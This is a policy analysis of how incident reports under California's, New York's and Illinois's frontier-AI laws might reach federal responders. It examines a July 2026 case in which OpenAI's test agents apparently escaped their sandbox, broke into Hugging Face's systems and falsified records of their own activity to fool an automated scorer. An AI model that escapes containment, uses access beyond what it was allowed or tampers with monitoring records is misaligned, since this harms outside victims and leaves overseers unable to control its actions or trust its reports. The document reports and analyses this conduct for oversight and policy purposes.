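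The change also sends reports about the same incident to different offices. *N.Y. General Municipal Law Section 995-B* (Public.Law) requires New York's municipalities and public authorities to report cybersecurity incidents to the homeland security division within 72 hours. Suppose an escaped model breaks into a city's computers and somebody is hurt. The city would report the intrusion to the homeland security division, and the developer would report the loss of control to the financial regulator. Each office would then have only one of the two reports, and the RAISE Act does not require the financial regulator to share the one it receives.

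New York's Attorney General is the only official who can sue a large developer for failing to report an incident, but she no longer receives the reports directly. They go to a separate office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). In November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit within her own office, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

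### Illinois's two recipients

Illinois chose much the same recipients as New York's June 2025 bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a frontier developer to report to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. The developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The act omits New York's alternative of counting from a determination that an incident has occurred, so there can be no dispute over which deadline applies.

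Illinois lawmakers also left out the phrase "Subject to" before the ordinary reporting duty. When lives are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and nothing in the wording suggests that this replaces the report to the state. Representative Daniel Didech, who carried the bill in the Illinois House, told Cities 92.9 that developers "must also" report to law enforcement or a public safety agency in such cases.

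Illinois's power to inform the federal government follows California's almost word for word. The Attorney General or the emergency agency "may transmit" incident reports to the legislature, the governor, "the federal government, or appropriate State agencies", and must strongly consider the same risks when doing so. But in Illinois both offices have the report from the start, and neither needs the other's permission to share it. The emergency agency can call the FBI while the Attorney General's lawyers are still reviewing the report for trade secrets. The arrangement could also fail if each office assumes that the other has called.

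Internal-use summaries are harder to share. Under the Illinois act, as under California's law, the power to transmit reports does not cover them, and only personnel "with a specific need to know" may have access.

Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, and say useful information could end up confined to a state agency in Illinois, for example. They argue that once a company has assessed a risk and told the state, it has done most of the work of reporting, and the benefit comes from giving the information to someone who can act on it. For national security and loss of control, they think this will often be the federal government, because states lack the staff, expertise and political legitimacy to take the lead. Internal assessments are also perhaps the most likely place to find warnings about models that nobody outside the company can test.

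Sharing the summaries carries risks, because a company may write a vaguer one if it expects several agencies to see it, and a leak could help someone steal the model. Arnold and Llerena accept that sharing requires firm confidentiality rules. Their criticism is somewhat too strong if it means that Illinois has banned sharing. Officials there could argue, as in California, that a federal responder needs to know, but they would lack clear permission to transmit the document. New York solved the problem by adding one phrase to its sharing provision to cover the summaries.

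Illinois gives employees better protection than California does. The state's Whistleblower Act bars employers from retaliating against an employee who tells "a government or law enforcement agency" about a practice that the employee believes in good faith is a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The employee does not have to work on safety or show that the danger could kill 50 people. An engineer who reported a harmless escape to the FBI would therefore have a fair chance of protection, if Illinois law covers the engineer's job. New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection of its own.

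Illinois's federal equivalence clause is stricter than New York's because a federal standard qualifies only if it also requires independent audits comparable to the state's own. A federal rule that dealt only with incident reporting could replace New York's reporting duty but not Illinois's, so developers would go on sending reports to Illinois. The Illinois clause is looser in that, if a federal standard did qualify, developers would not have to send the state copies of their federal reports.

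### The three laws compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm | Same | Same |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
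| Recipient of ordinary report | Cal OES | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management and homeland security agency, and Attorney General |
| Power to send incident reports to federal agencies | Optional; the law names the federal government | Optional; the law refers only to "other governmental entities" | Optional; the law names the federal government |
| Power to send internal-use summaries to federal agencies | Not mentioned | Optional | Not mentioned |
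| Secrecy of incident reports | Exempt from state public records law | Exempt, including after transfer to another governmental entity | Exempt from state public records law |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First annual report | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

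Some published comparisons of these laws can mislead because they describe New York's June 2025 bill. For example, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* uses the older, broader definition of an incident as an event that shows an increased risk of critical harm.

### One incident, several reports

Suppose a large developer offers a model in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers find evidence that an escaped copy of the model disrupted a clinic's computers and that a patient was hurt as a result. They confirm the cause on 10 March, and nobody else is in danger.

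The company must report to New York and both Illinois offices by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. California's deadline is 16 March if the company discovered the incident on the first day, or 25 March if discovery means confirming the cause. One injury thus leads to reports to four offices in three states, over as much as three weeks. If more people had been in imminent danger, the company would also have had to alert an appropriate authority by Tuesday morning. One call to the FBI would probably have satisfied that requirement in all three states.

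Reporting to one state does not excuse a developer from reporting to another. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act describes its duties as "cumulative" with those under other laws, and the other two acts do not accept a report to a different state as a substitute. According to JD Supra, companies will probably design their procedures around New York's shorter deadline, and Illinois's law makes this more likely. A company might then send everyone the same report on 4 March. California would benefit from receiving it up to three weeks sooner, but all four offices would receive a description written before the company had confirmed the cause. If the company instead waited to report to California, Cal OES would receive a better account than the offices that were told first. The company may correct its earlier reports, but none of the three laws requires it to.

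The offices would also read the reports differently. Analysts at Cal-CSIC, the cybersecurity unit in Cal OES, might recognize the method of intrusion. Illinois's emergency managers would probably think about hospitals and other services at risk, while the Attorney General's lawyers might look for a violation. New York's staff, whose department knows how to supervise large companies, could ask for more information. The offices might learn a good deal more about an incident if they talked to each other.

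Each state must review the reports it receives, but none of the three laws requires it to ask whether another state has received a report about the same incident. New York's statute lists "the need for coordinating with other governmental agencies" only as a factor to consider when deciding whether to share a report. In Illinois, the emergency agency must consult the Attorney General when it sets up the reporting system and writes the annual report, but the two offices can review an individual incident separately.

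A state willing to share a report with another state might still hesitate, because only New York's wording, "other governmental entities", plainly includes other states. Illinois law allows its offices to send reports to "appropriate State agencies", and the capital "S" suggests agencies of Illinois. An Illinois official therefore has clearer permission to share a report with the FBI than with Cal OES. California's list of recipients, on its most natural reading, has a similar limit.

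A federal agency that received two of these reports might not realize that they described the same event. The reports do not have to include the model's name or a shared reference number, and their dates could differ if one employee recorded when the model escaped and another recorded when the patient was hurt. The annual reports will not help much, because they are anonymized. An analyst who added up the three states' figures could count the same injured patient three times.

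Duplicate reports give the federal government more chances to hear about an incident. If three states each had a 50% chance of passing on a report and decided independently, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would pass it on. In practice, their decisions would not be independent. A description that seemed too vague to act on in New York would probably seem just as vague in Illinois, and officials who knew that other states had the same report might reasonably assume that someone had already passed it on.

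## What state officials say they do with reports

The state laws let officials decide whether to pass a report to federal responders, so whether a report gets there depends largely on how their offices handle it. Only California's reporting duty is in force so far, and the public evidence of what officials there do with reports is mainly a web page, one morning of testimony and some announcements from the governor's office.

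### The California portal

On the web page for Cal-CSIC's reporting portal, Cal OES invites "members of the public and frontier developers" to file critical safety incident reports and internal-use summaries confidentially. The invitation is probably loosely worded, since members of the public would have no internal-use summaries to file.

The page does not state who reads a report, how soon, or when that person would call a federal agency. Cal OES may have decided this privately, since agencies often keep their emergency procedures to themselves. The page shows only that the state has built a way to report. Outsiders cannot request the files to find out whether anyone has used it, because reports from both companies and employees are exempt from the public records law, according to a copy of the bill hosted by the law firm Sidley.

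### Federal seats at Cal-CSIC

Cal-CSIC has closer ties to federal agencies than its web page suggests. The statute that governs it, in a copy published by the legal database Counsel Stack, lists the organizations whose representatives make up the center. Most are Californian, such as the Highway Patrol and the state universities, but they also include the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard. The center's Cyber Incident Response Team, which helps law enforcement with computer crime, draws its staff from the same organizations. Cal-CSIC might therefore be able to relay a report to a federal agency by telling that agency's representative at the center.

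It is hard to judge how often this could happen. California can reserve a seat at the center for the FBI but cannot order the FBI to fill it, and a federal agent who works there does not necessarily have access to the AI portal.

The statute also contains a stronger duty than anything in SB 53. Cal-CSIC "shall operate in close coordination" with DHS's national cybersecurity center, whose work CISA now does, including by sharing cyber threat information supplied by private companies. If a developer reported that a runaway model had broken into a hospital's network and injured a patient, the flaw the model exploited and the internet addresses it attacked from would be cyber threat information on any ordinary reading. An official could reasonably conclude that the older law requires Cal-CSIC to share those details with CISA, even though SB 53 makes forwarding the report optional.

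The first reading is somewhat more convincing because officials can obey both laws by sending CISA the technical details and deciding separately about the rest of the report. A cautious lawyer might still argue that SB 53's discretion should prevail because that law is newer and more specific. Even if the older duty applies, it has no deadline and would be little help with an incident that involved no hacking, such as a model helping somebody make a pathogen.

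### The August 2026 hearing

On 10 August 2026 the Assembly's privacy committee and its select committee on cybersecurity held a joint hearing on frontier AI. They had scheduled it before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, but that incident took up much of the discussion. CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), garbles names and attributes some remarks to the wrong speaker, though the meaning is usually clear.

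Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, was the main witness for the state. His division runs both Cal-CSIC and the State Threat Assessment Center, the state's fusion center. Snow told the committees that Cal-CSIC was "in direct coordination" with CISA, the FBI, DHS, the national network of fusion centers, California's fusion centers, MS-ISAC, infrastructure operators and private security firms.

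This is the best public evidence that a relay could work, because it comes from the official in charge and names the agencies that would matter most. But it is unclear what the coordination was about. Snow had just described the summer's AI intrusions and the procedures Cal-CSIC was writing for extreme AI incidents. He could have meant that these agencies were discussing the intrusions, helping with the procedures, or only dealing with Cal-CSIC routinely, as would be true of almost any state cybersecurity center. He did not claim that Cal-CSIC had ever passed on a report made under SB 53.

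He also left out CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models. The only witness to mention it was John Lindsay of OpenAI, who told the committees that the company had begun sharing lessons from the incident with CAISI and its British counterpart. If Cal-CSIC has no regular contact with CAISI, its staff would probably take an AI incident to CISA or the FBI. Those agencies know how to investigate an intrusion, but they would need to ask CAISI or the developer what the model was likely to do next.

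Snow also said that Cal-CSIC "is establishing standard operating procedures" so that the state would have clear response options and involve the right agencies when somebody reported an extreme AI incident. SB 53 had been in effect for more than seven months when he said this. His admission that the procedures were unfinished is stronger evidence than the list of partners, because officials have little reason to make themselves sound less ready than they are. Officials who received a serious report in the first half of 2026 would probably have known whom to call but would have had no settled rule about when to call them.

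Other parts of the testimony suggest that Cal-CSIC approaches the reports as a cybersecurity office would. Snow expected the internal-use summaries to help it identify "risk patterns which threat actors may seek to exploit". That is a sensible use, but an analyst looking mainly for weaknesses hackers could use might pass over a sentence about a model resisting its developer's monitoring. Snow did understand, though, that a model can be dangerous without a hacker behind it. He stressed that no human had directed the summer's intrusions, and that the systems' own developers had been training or testing them.

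Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. He replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and on sharing information, and that the OpenAI incident had not met SB 53's threshold. He gave no number, and Bauer-Kahan did not press him for one. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later quoted his remark about the threshold as an acknowledgment of the law's limits.

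Snow's reply does not establish whether the portal had received any reports. The portal may have been empty, in which case "none" would have been the natural answer, though an awkward one for an official who had just praised the law. He may equally have believed that he should not discuss confidential filings, or have thought the question was about OpenAI. The first official count should come in the annual report due on 1 January 2027.

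Asking about the internal-use summaries would have revealed more. They are due whether or not an incident occurs, so some could have arrived by August. Snow said only that Cal OES "can receive" them.

Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had told the company witnesses that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her doubt came partly from the law's thresholds, which she said no company had met when the bill passed, and it is not evidence that a company broke the law. But she chaired a committee that helped write the act and did not know whether it was working, so whatever Cal OES had learned from the portal had apparently not reached her.

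Neither company witness said their company had filed a report or a summary. Kyla Guru of Anthropic suggested that lawmakers reconsider how much training makes a model "frontier", since one of the models in her company's incidents fell below that level. Lindsay said he was not a policy expert, and that OpenAI could not determine the legal classification of its incident until its investigation was over.

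The discussion of the threshold was confused. Bauer-Kahan described a reportable loss of control as one that could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, but a single injury is enough if the loss of control caused it. When she repeated similar figures to Snow, he did not correct her. The committees' background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), mentions incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but not a model deceiving its developer. Snow's conclusion about OpenAI could still be right. But if the staff who answer developers' questions also overlook deception, companies may never file some near-miss reports that could have warned federal agencies early.

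No legislator at the hearing asked Snow which federal agency would hear about a serious report first, or how soon. The closest question came from Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who chaired the hearing. She asked the two companies whether they were sharing newly found software flaws immediately, and with whom, mentioning MS-ISAC. Lindsay described OpenAI's programs for giving defenders access to its models, and Guru talked about why organizations take so long to install fixes. Neither named a government office that received the information.

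Snow later described MS-ISAC as a source of warnings for California. He said the state gains "a lot of information" from the center and passes it to state bodies. This is useful, but relaying incident reports to federal responders would require information to flow out of California. Snow also spoke of sharing information with federal partners and other states, and noted that New York and Illinois had passed laws like SB 53. He did not mention any arrangement for exchanging incident reports with them.

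Snow also acknowledged that the state had learned of the summer's intrusions from the companies' voluntary public disclosures, which federal officials could read as soon as the state could. Bauer-Kahan thought such disclosures were probably more helpful than anything California would receive under SB 53.

### The governor's actions since August

On the morning of the hearing, Governor Newsom ordered a new AI Cyber Defense Program within Cal-CSIC. Its staff will use AI to find software flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks, according to *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (Governor of California, 2026). Each state agency must also appoint an AI cybersecurity officer. The program could give Cal-CSIC staff who can understand a developer's report and explain it to a federal counterpart. But its stated purpose is to protect California's own systems and infrastructure,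 and the announcement includes no procedure for notifying federal agencies.

An executive order on AI safety followed on 18 September. It directed California's Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and convene experts, who had two months to recommend changes to state law. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), the changes under consideration include:

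- placing independent auditors inside AI companies;
- having independent organizations verify the companies' safety documents;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a loss of control like the one at Hugging Face.

The wider definition would matter most for relaying reports to federal agencies, since state officials cannot forward a report that a developer never had to make. But as announced, the order does not tell Cal OES when to contact a federal agency. Newsom complained that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, and called on Congress and the president to adopt California's framework or build on it.

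The recommendations, which remain proposals, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set safety standards for AI companies, require independent testing and expand incident reporting. Developers would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input. None of the headline recommendations deals with notifying federal agencies.

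A power to order shutdowns would let the state act on an alarming report as well as pass it on. If the model were running only on its developer's computers, a shutdown order might end the emergency without federal help. The order would do much less about a copy on rented servers in another country, because the developer may be unable to switch that copy off. State officials would still need the FBI or another federal agency, and they might lose time by waiting to see whether their own order worked.

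Cal OES could write a notification procedure under existing law. In November, outside experts still regarded the handling of reports as an open question. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, lists how to triage information about AI incidents among the early design choices that will shape California's approach for years. One contributor, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES, which may help answer the question.

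### The AI cybersecurity playbook

A separate law, AB 979, requires Cal-CSIC to produce a California AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook by 1 January 2027. The playbook will be a guide to sharing information about threats to AI systems and weaknesses in them. Irwin wrote the bill, which passed the Assembly 78–0 before the Senate amended it. Snow told the August hearing that the playbook was still in development.

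California's version is modeled on a federal playbook that CISA's partnership with industry released in the last week of the Biden administration. Under the federal playbook, companies share information voluntarily and mark it with a color code that shows how widely recipients may share it. California went further in one respect. According to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), companies that sell AI services to the state will have to disclose known threats and vulnerabilities. The statute limits this duty to the services the state is buying. Other companies may take part voluntarily.

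AB 979 requires Cal-CSIC to study how the federal government runs its own playbook, but not to create a procedure for notifying federal agencies. It also seems to prevent some federal sharing. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, information about cyber threat indicators or defensive measures shared through the playbook is confidential, and only approved state employees and state contractors may receive it. This restriction applies "notwithstanding any other law", so it appears to override Cal-CSIC's older duty to share threat information with DHS. An FBI agent stationed at Cal-CSIC is not a state employee, so the agent could not see the information either.

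Suppose a company that sells a chatbot to a state department learns that someone has found a way to take control of the model. If the company tells Cal-CSIC through the playbook, the state apparently cannot pass the technical details to CISA. If the episode also injures somebody and becomes a critical safety incident, the company must file an SB 53 report, which Cal OES may send to the federal government. State officials could then have the same facts in two documents with opposite rules on sharing. They could probably forward the SB 53 report safely, but if the playbook report had the better technical account, they would have to ask the company to send that account again by another route.

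The restriction is understandable because companies share more when they know who will see the information. The California Assembly analysis describes it as a safeguard but does not discuss how it affects federal agencies. The company may still call CISA itself, and Cal-CSIC could use the playbook to advise companies to do so.

Cal OES expected the playbook to cost about $713,000 in the first year and $463,000 a year after that until it was finished. These estimates included two temporary staff with technical expertise in AI.

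### New York's new office

New York's office, DIGIT, is much newer. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 and opened its reporting portal on 10 November, a little over seven weeks before developers' duty to report takes effect. This gives companies time to learn the system before the 72-hour deadline applies to them.

The portal's opening does not show whom DIGIT would call in Washington. According to Snow, Cal-CSIC has federal agencies among its members and eight years of working relationships. DIGIT has to build such contacts or use those of New York's homeland security division. Two officials could arrange for DIGIT to use the division's contacts with a phone call, but they would need to do it before the first urgent report arrives.

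### MS-ISAC and CISA under financial pressure

Two of the organizations on Snow's list have had funding problems. Federal funding for MS-ISAC ended in late 2025, according to the Governor of California. For more than two decades, the center had given thousands of state, local, tribal and territorial governments 24-hour monitoring, threat intelligence and incident coordination at no direct cost. It is now moving to paid services, which the governor's office expects to strain smaller jurisdictions.

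California responded by buying a statewide membership, and Cal OES now offers free enrollment to the state's public bodies, including local and tribal governments. Snow's claim of a working link with MS-ISAC is therefore credible, but California's taxpayers now pay for that link. Public bodies elsewhere may drop out if neither they nor their state pays. If Cal-CSIC used MS-ISAC to warn other governments about a runaway model, a small water utility in another state might not receive the warning.

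MS-ISAC was better suited to sending warnings than to relaying confidential reports. An alert about a software flaw is useful because it reaches many governments that need to fix it. A developer's account of how its model escaped may contain trade secrets, so Cal OES would want to send it only to a few named people. MS-ISAC's loss of federal funding therefore matters more for protecting possible victims than for getting the original report to the FBI.

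The change at CISA could affect the report itself. The Trump administration's proposed budget for fiscal year 2027 would cut the agency by roughly $707 million, or about 30% of earlier funding, according to California Governor Gavin Newsom, which implies a previous budget of about $2.4 billion. His office warns that the cut would reduce field support, incident response and defensive tools. Newsom is in open conflict with the administration over AI and has a reason to present the cut in the worst light. The cut is also only a proposal, and the budget total does not show how many CISA employees would lose their jobs or which ones.

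Even so, a state would turn first to CISA's field support and incident response staff. With no designated recipient, passing on a report depends heavily on people in Sacramento knowing people in Washington or in CISA's regional offices. An agency can lose those connections faster than it loses its formal responsibilities. If a Cal-CSIC analyst's usual contact leaves and nobody takes over the work, officials at both offices might still say they coordinate, but an urgent report could sit in the wrong inbox.

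California's capacity also depends partly on federal money. The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created with $1 billion, is near the end of its current funding. Congress has advanced a bipartisan bill to keep the program authorized, but its long-term funding remains uncertain. Cal-CSIC must report to the Legislature on how the state spends these grants. Its report for the 2024–25 fiscal year is due on 31 December 2026, and its first annual report on AI incidents and the new playbook are due the next day.

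## The 2026 incidents as a test of the channel

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California's reporting duty had been in force for more than six months. In the simplest version of the state-first channel, OpenAI would have told Cal OES, whose staff would have decided whether to call the FBI or CISA. Instead, OpenAI announced the breach publicly, Cal OES concluded that the law had not required a report, and OpenAI said it had contacted the authorities itself.

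### What OpenAI knew and when

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the warning signs back to 26 May, when agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted security staff, who traced the problem to a test of the models' hacking skills. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to an internal service that agents had taken over. OpenAI took the service offline and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day, but hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

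The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced the breach and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A third alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests. On 20 July the two companies compared findings, and OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public on 21 July.

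Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, date OpenAI's discovery of the escape to "July 18 or 19". The technical report supports only the later date, because it puts the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, which was 5:03 that morning in California.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company missed or failed to act on warning signs. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how the agents had been working together, although other employees had seen parts of it. This matters because each state's reporting deadline starts from what the developer knows.

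### The categories that require harm

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told the August hearing that the breach had not met SB 53's threshold, but did not say which one. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the law.

Computing power could be one reason, since all four categories apply only to frontier models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that did most of the hacking. OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale but does not say how much computing power it used to train either. Arnold and Llerena treat both as frontier models. If they are right, the answer depends on what the agents did and what harm followed.

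The category for stolen or altered model weights does not fit. OpenAI has reported that the agents took credentials, private code and some data, but not that they took any frontier model's weights. The category also requires a death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either.

The breach is closer in kind to harm from a catastrophic risk, but not in size. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control, and the breach involved both. But the definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

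A loss of control is reportable under this category only if it kills or injures somebody, so OpenAI does not need to argue that it kept control of its models. Most people would say that it lost control. John Lindsay of OpenAI was more cautious at the hearing, where he said that the term has technical and legal meanings. He said the company considers whether a model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether humans could contain it. On that approach, OpenAI could argue that agents trying to pass a test were still doing roughly what it had asked.

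### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The remaining category, deception, does not require harm. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three elements: the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, it must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and the episode must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. They say the breach may meet one or more of these elements, but find it far less clear that it meets all three.

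They wrote about the first element in July, when the public could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Better evidence came on 26 August, when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents had tried to falsify records of their own activity. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to mislead the test's automated scorer, not a human. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

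Fooling the scorer is better read as deceiving "the frontier developer", which the statute requires, because the developer is a company that watches millions of test runs mostly through software. If deceiving the software did not count, the category would cover less each year as developers automated more of their monitoring. The agents also expected the scorer to look for cheating, so it was at least partly a form of monitoring. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that a scorer only marks a test and that fooling it is cheating, which is bad behavior but does not subvert a safety control.

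OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, though Wijk and colleagues found altered passages in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All of these alterations were small tests. The law may cover even failed attempts, because it refers to a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls, which describes a purpose.

The law's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category. It covers "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer, according to the wording reproduced in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. If a model escaped from a test and injured somebody, the developer would have to report it like any other injury. Some press accounts get the second element wrong by applying the exception more broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s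 Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local describes the reporting duty as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation".

The mistake could do some harm if it spreads. Developers test their most capable models before release, often with safeguards turned off, so many of the worst incidents may begin in a test. An engineer who believed the law exempted all evaluations might never mention such an incident to the company's lawyers.

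OpenAI's test measured whether models could find and exploit flaws in software. It invited agents to defeat the security controls of practice targets, but not OpenAI's own. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met, and the evidence since July gives little reason to disagree.

They consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. They point out that almost every improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of its actions, and that a breach that hurt nobody is a long way from mass casualties. But OpenAI itself described the event in grave terms. Common Dreams quotes its July statement calling the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", and the technical report describes "a critical shift in the security landscape". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". OpenAI's public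 statements would make it awkward for the company to tell California that the risk had not materially increased.

The dispute is partly about what "demonstrates" means. If the incident itself has to make a catastrophe more likely, the breach probably does not qualify, since OpenAI shut the research model down afterward. There is a good argument that it qualifies if an incident only has to reveal a greater risk than people had recognized. This broader reading suits a law meant to inform the government, but a judge could reasonably prefer the narrower one because the statute also provides for fines.

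Cal OES's conclusion is therefore defensible but less obvious than Snow made it sound. He gave it on 10 August, more than two weeks before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings on the falsified records. As quoted, the spokesperson's later statement to Mission Local does not address deception.

Arnold and Llerena object that the category depends on findings that should come after the report. It takes an investigation to find out whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event points to a wider danger, and the report is supposed to give officials the information to start one. SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from filing a report while it is still unsure, but a company that expects lawsuits has a reason not to call an incident a "critical safety incident" before it has to.

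Earlier bills might have covered the breach. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have. The breach fits the broader list of incidents in New York's June 2025 bill much better than it fits the final RAISE Act. But the June bill also required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument in New York.

### If the deadlines had applied

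If the breach had been reportable, the deadline would have depended on when it was discovered. California allows 15 days, while the New York and Illinois laws, which were not yet in force, set a limit of 72 hours.

| Event treated as the discovery | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents reach the internet, and a team notices at about this time | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: first security alert | 30 June | 12 July |
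| 5 July: second alert | 8 July | 20 July |
| 19 July: third alert | 22 July | 3 August |
| 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

The most natural dates from which to count the deadlines are 19 and 20 July, and under either one the report could have arrived after the intrusion had ended. Using 18 July, the earlier date that Covino and colleagues mention, would move the deadlines only to 21 July and 2 August. A company that took its full 15 days from 19 July would have told Cal OES three weeks after the agents' last actions at Hugging Face and almost two weeks after the public announcement. Even a 72-hour report could have arrived a day after that announcement. Cal OES would then have had to review the report before forwarding it to a federal agency whose staff could already have read the announcement on OpenAI's website.

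A report under the deception category might have come even later, because the duty to report arguably starts only when the developer learns of the deception. OpenAI agreed to the outside investigation on 29 July. If, for example, its staff had first recognized the falsified records that day, California's deadline would have been 13 August. This argument would be weaker in New York, where the test is whether the company has facts that support a reasonable belief, but the reporting period there still could not begin before the company had those facts.

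With earlier discovery, a report could have reached the state before the intrusion. A 72-hour report about the activity in late May would have arrived six weeks before it. Under the same deadline, reports of the 27 June and 5 July alerts would both have been due by 8 July, three days before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. California's 15-day deadline would have been much less useful, because a report of the 27 June alert would have been due in the middle of the intrusion, and a report of the 5 July alert a week after it ended.

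A shorter deadline would have helped only if the earlier events were reportable, and they were even further from the statutory categories than the breach was. Nobody was hurt, and the company did not yet know of an attack on an outside organization. A broader definition of an incident would therefore have mattered more.

It is also unclear whose knowledge would count. In May, one internal team had the relevant facts, and in early July the incident-response leaders still did not know the significance of what others had seen. Courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company, which would favor an early discovery date. A developer could argue that several people who each knew only part of what had happened had not "discovered" anything.

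Even a prompt report might have seemed unremarkable, because on 27 June OpenAI's responders believed that the test could safely continue and would presumably have said so. Officials in Sacramento, or in Washington if Cal OES had forwarded the report, would have needed unusual confidence to disagree. At best, somebody at CAISI might have called to ask what the agents were doing and whether anyone had checked earlier tests. That could have made managers look harder before the tests resumed on 7 July, but this is speculation. No federal agency had a general power to order a pause.

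Better monitoring inside OpenAI would probably have helped more. The company calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Staff could then have stopped the test themselves, without a relay to federal responders.

The state laws require the developer to report, but in this case the developer, OpenAI, was the last to understand what had happened. Hugging Face knew from its own investigation that someone's AI agent had attacked it, and its records contained a technical trace pointing to OpenAI. OpenAI had opened a security incident on 5 July. The companies were in contact on 17 July but did not connect their investigations until 20 July. A federal agency that had heard from both companies might have made the connection sooner, which a state office that hears only from the developer could not have done.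 This is an argument for getting reports quickly to an agency that also hears from victims.

### Who told the federal government

In the week of the disclosure, KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg that the company "communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities" about the breach. If so, OpenAI contacted them well before California's 15 days would have run out. But the statement as KQED gives it includes no agency or date. It could refer to an urgent call to the FBI on 20 July or to emails sent around the time of the announcement, and it does not establish that any of the authorities were federal.

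Lindsay told the committees at the 10 August hearing that OpenAI had begun sharing lessons from the breach with CAISI. In the CalMatters transcript, an OpenAI speaker, evidently Lindsay under the wrong name, also described a meeting with CISA the previous week at Black Hat, a security conference. That meeting was about protecting industrial systems from AI-enabled attacks, so it is poor evidence that anyone had formally notified CISA of the breach. Both contacts seem to have come after the emergency was over.

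On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 28 other House members wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They asked what internal rules governed when the company had to tell law enforcement or state and federal agencies, and whether staff had followed them. They also asked whether OpenAI had shared any information about this incident with the government, and whether CISA knew of the software flaws that the models had found.

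OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, Casar (2026) complained that the response named no law enforcement body or government agency, and asked for full answers by 15 September. He also objected that OpenAI had not released its logs or disclosed how often its models had acted outside their authorized limits in the past year.

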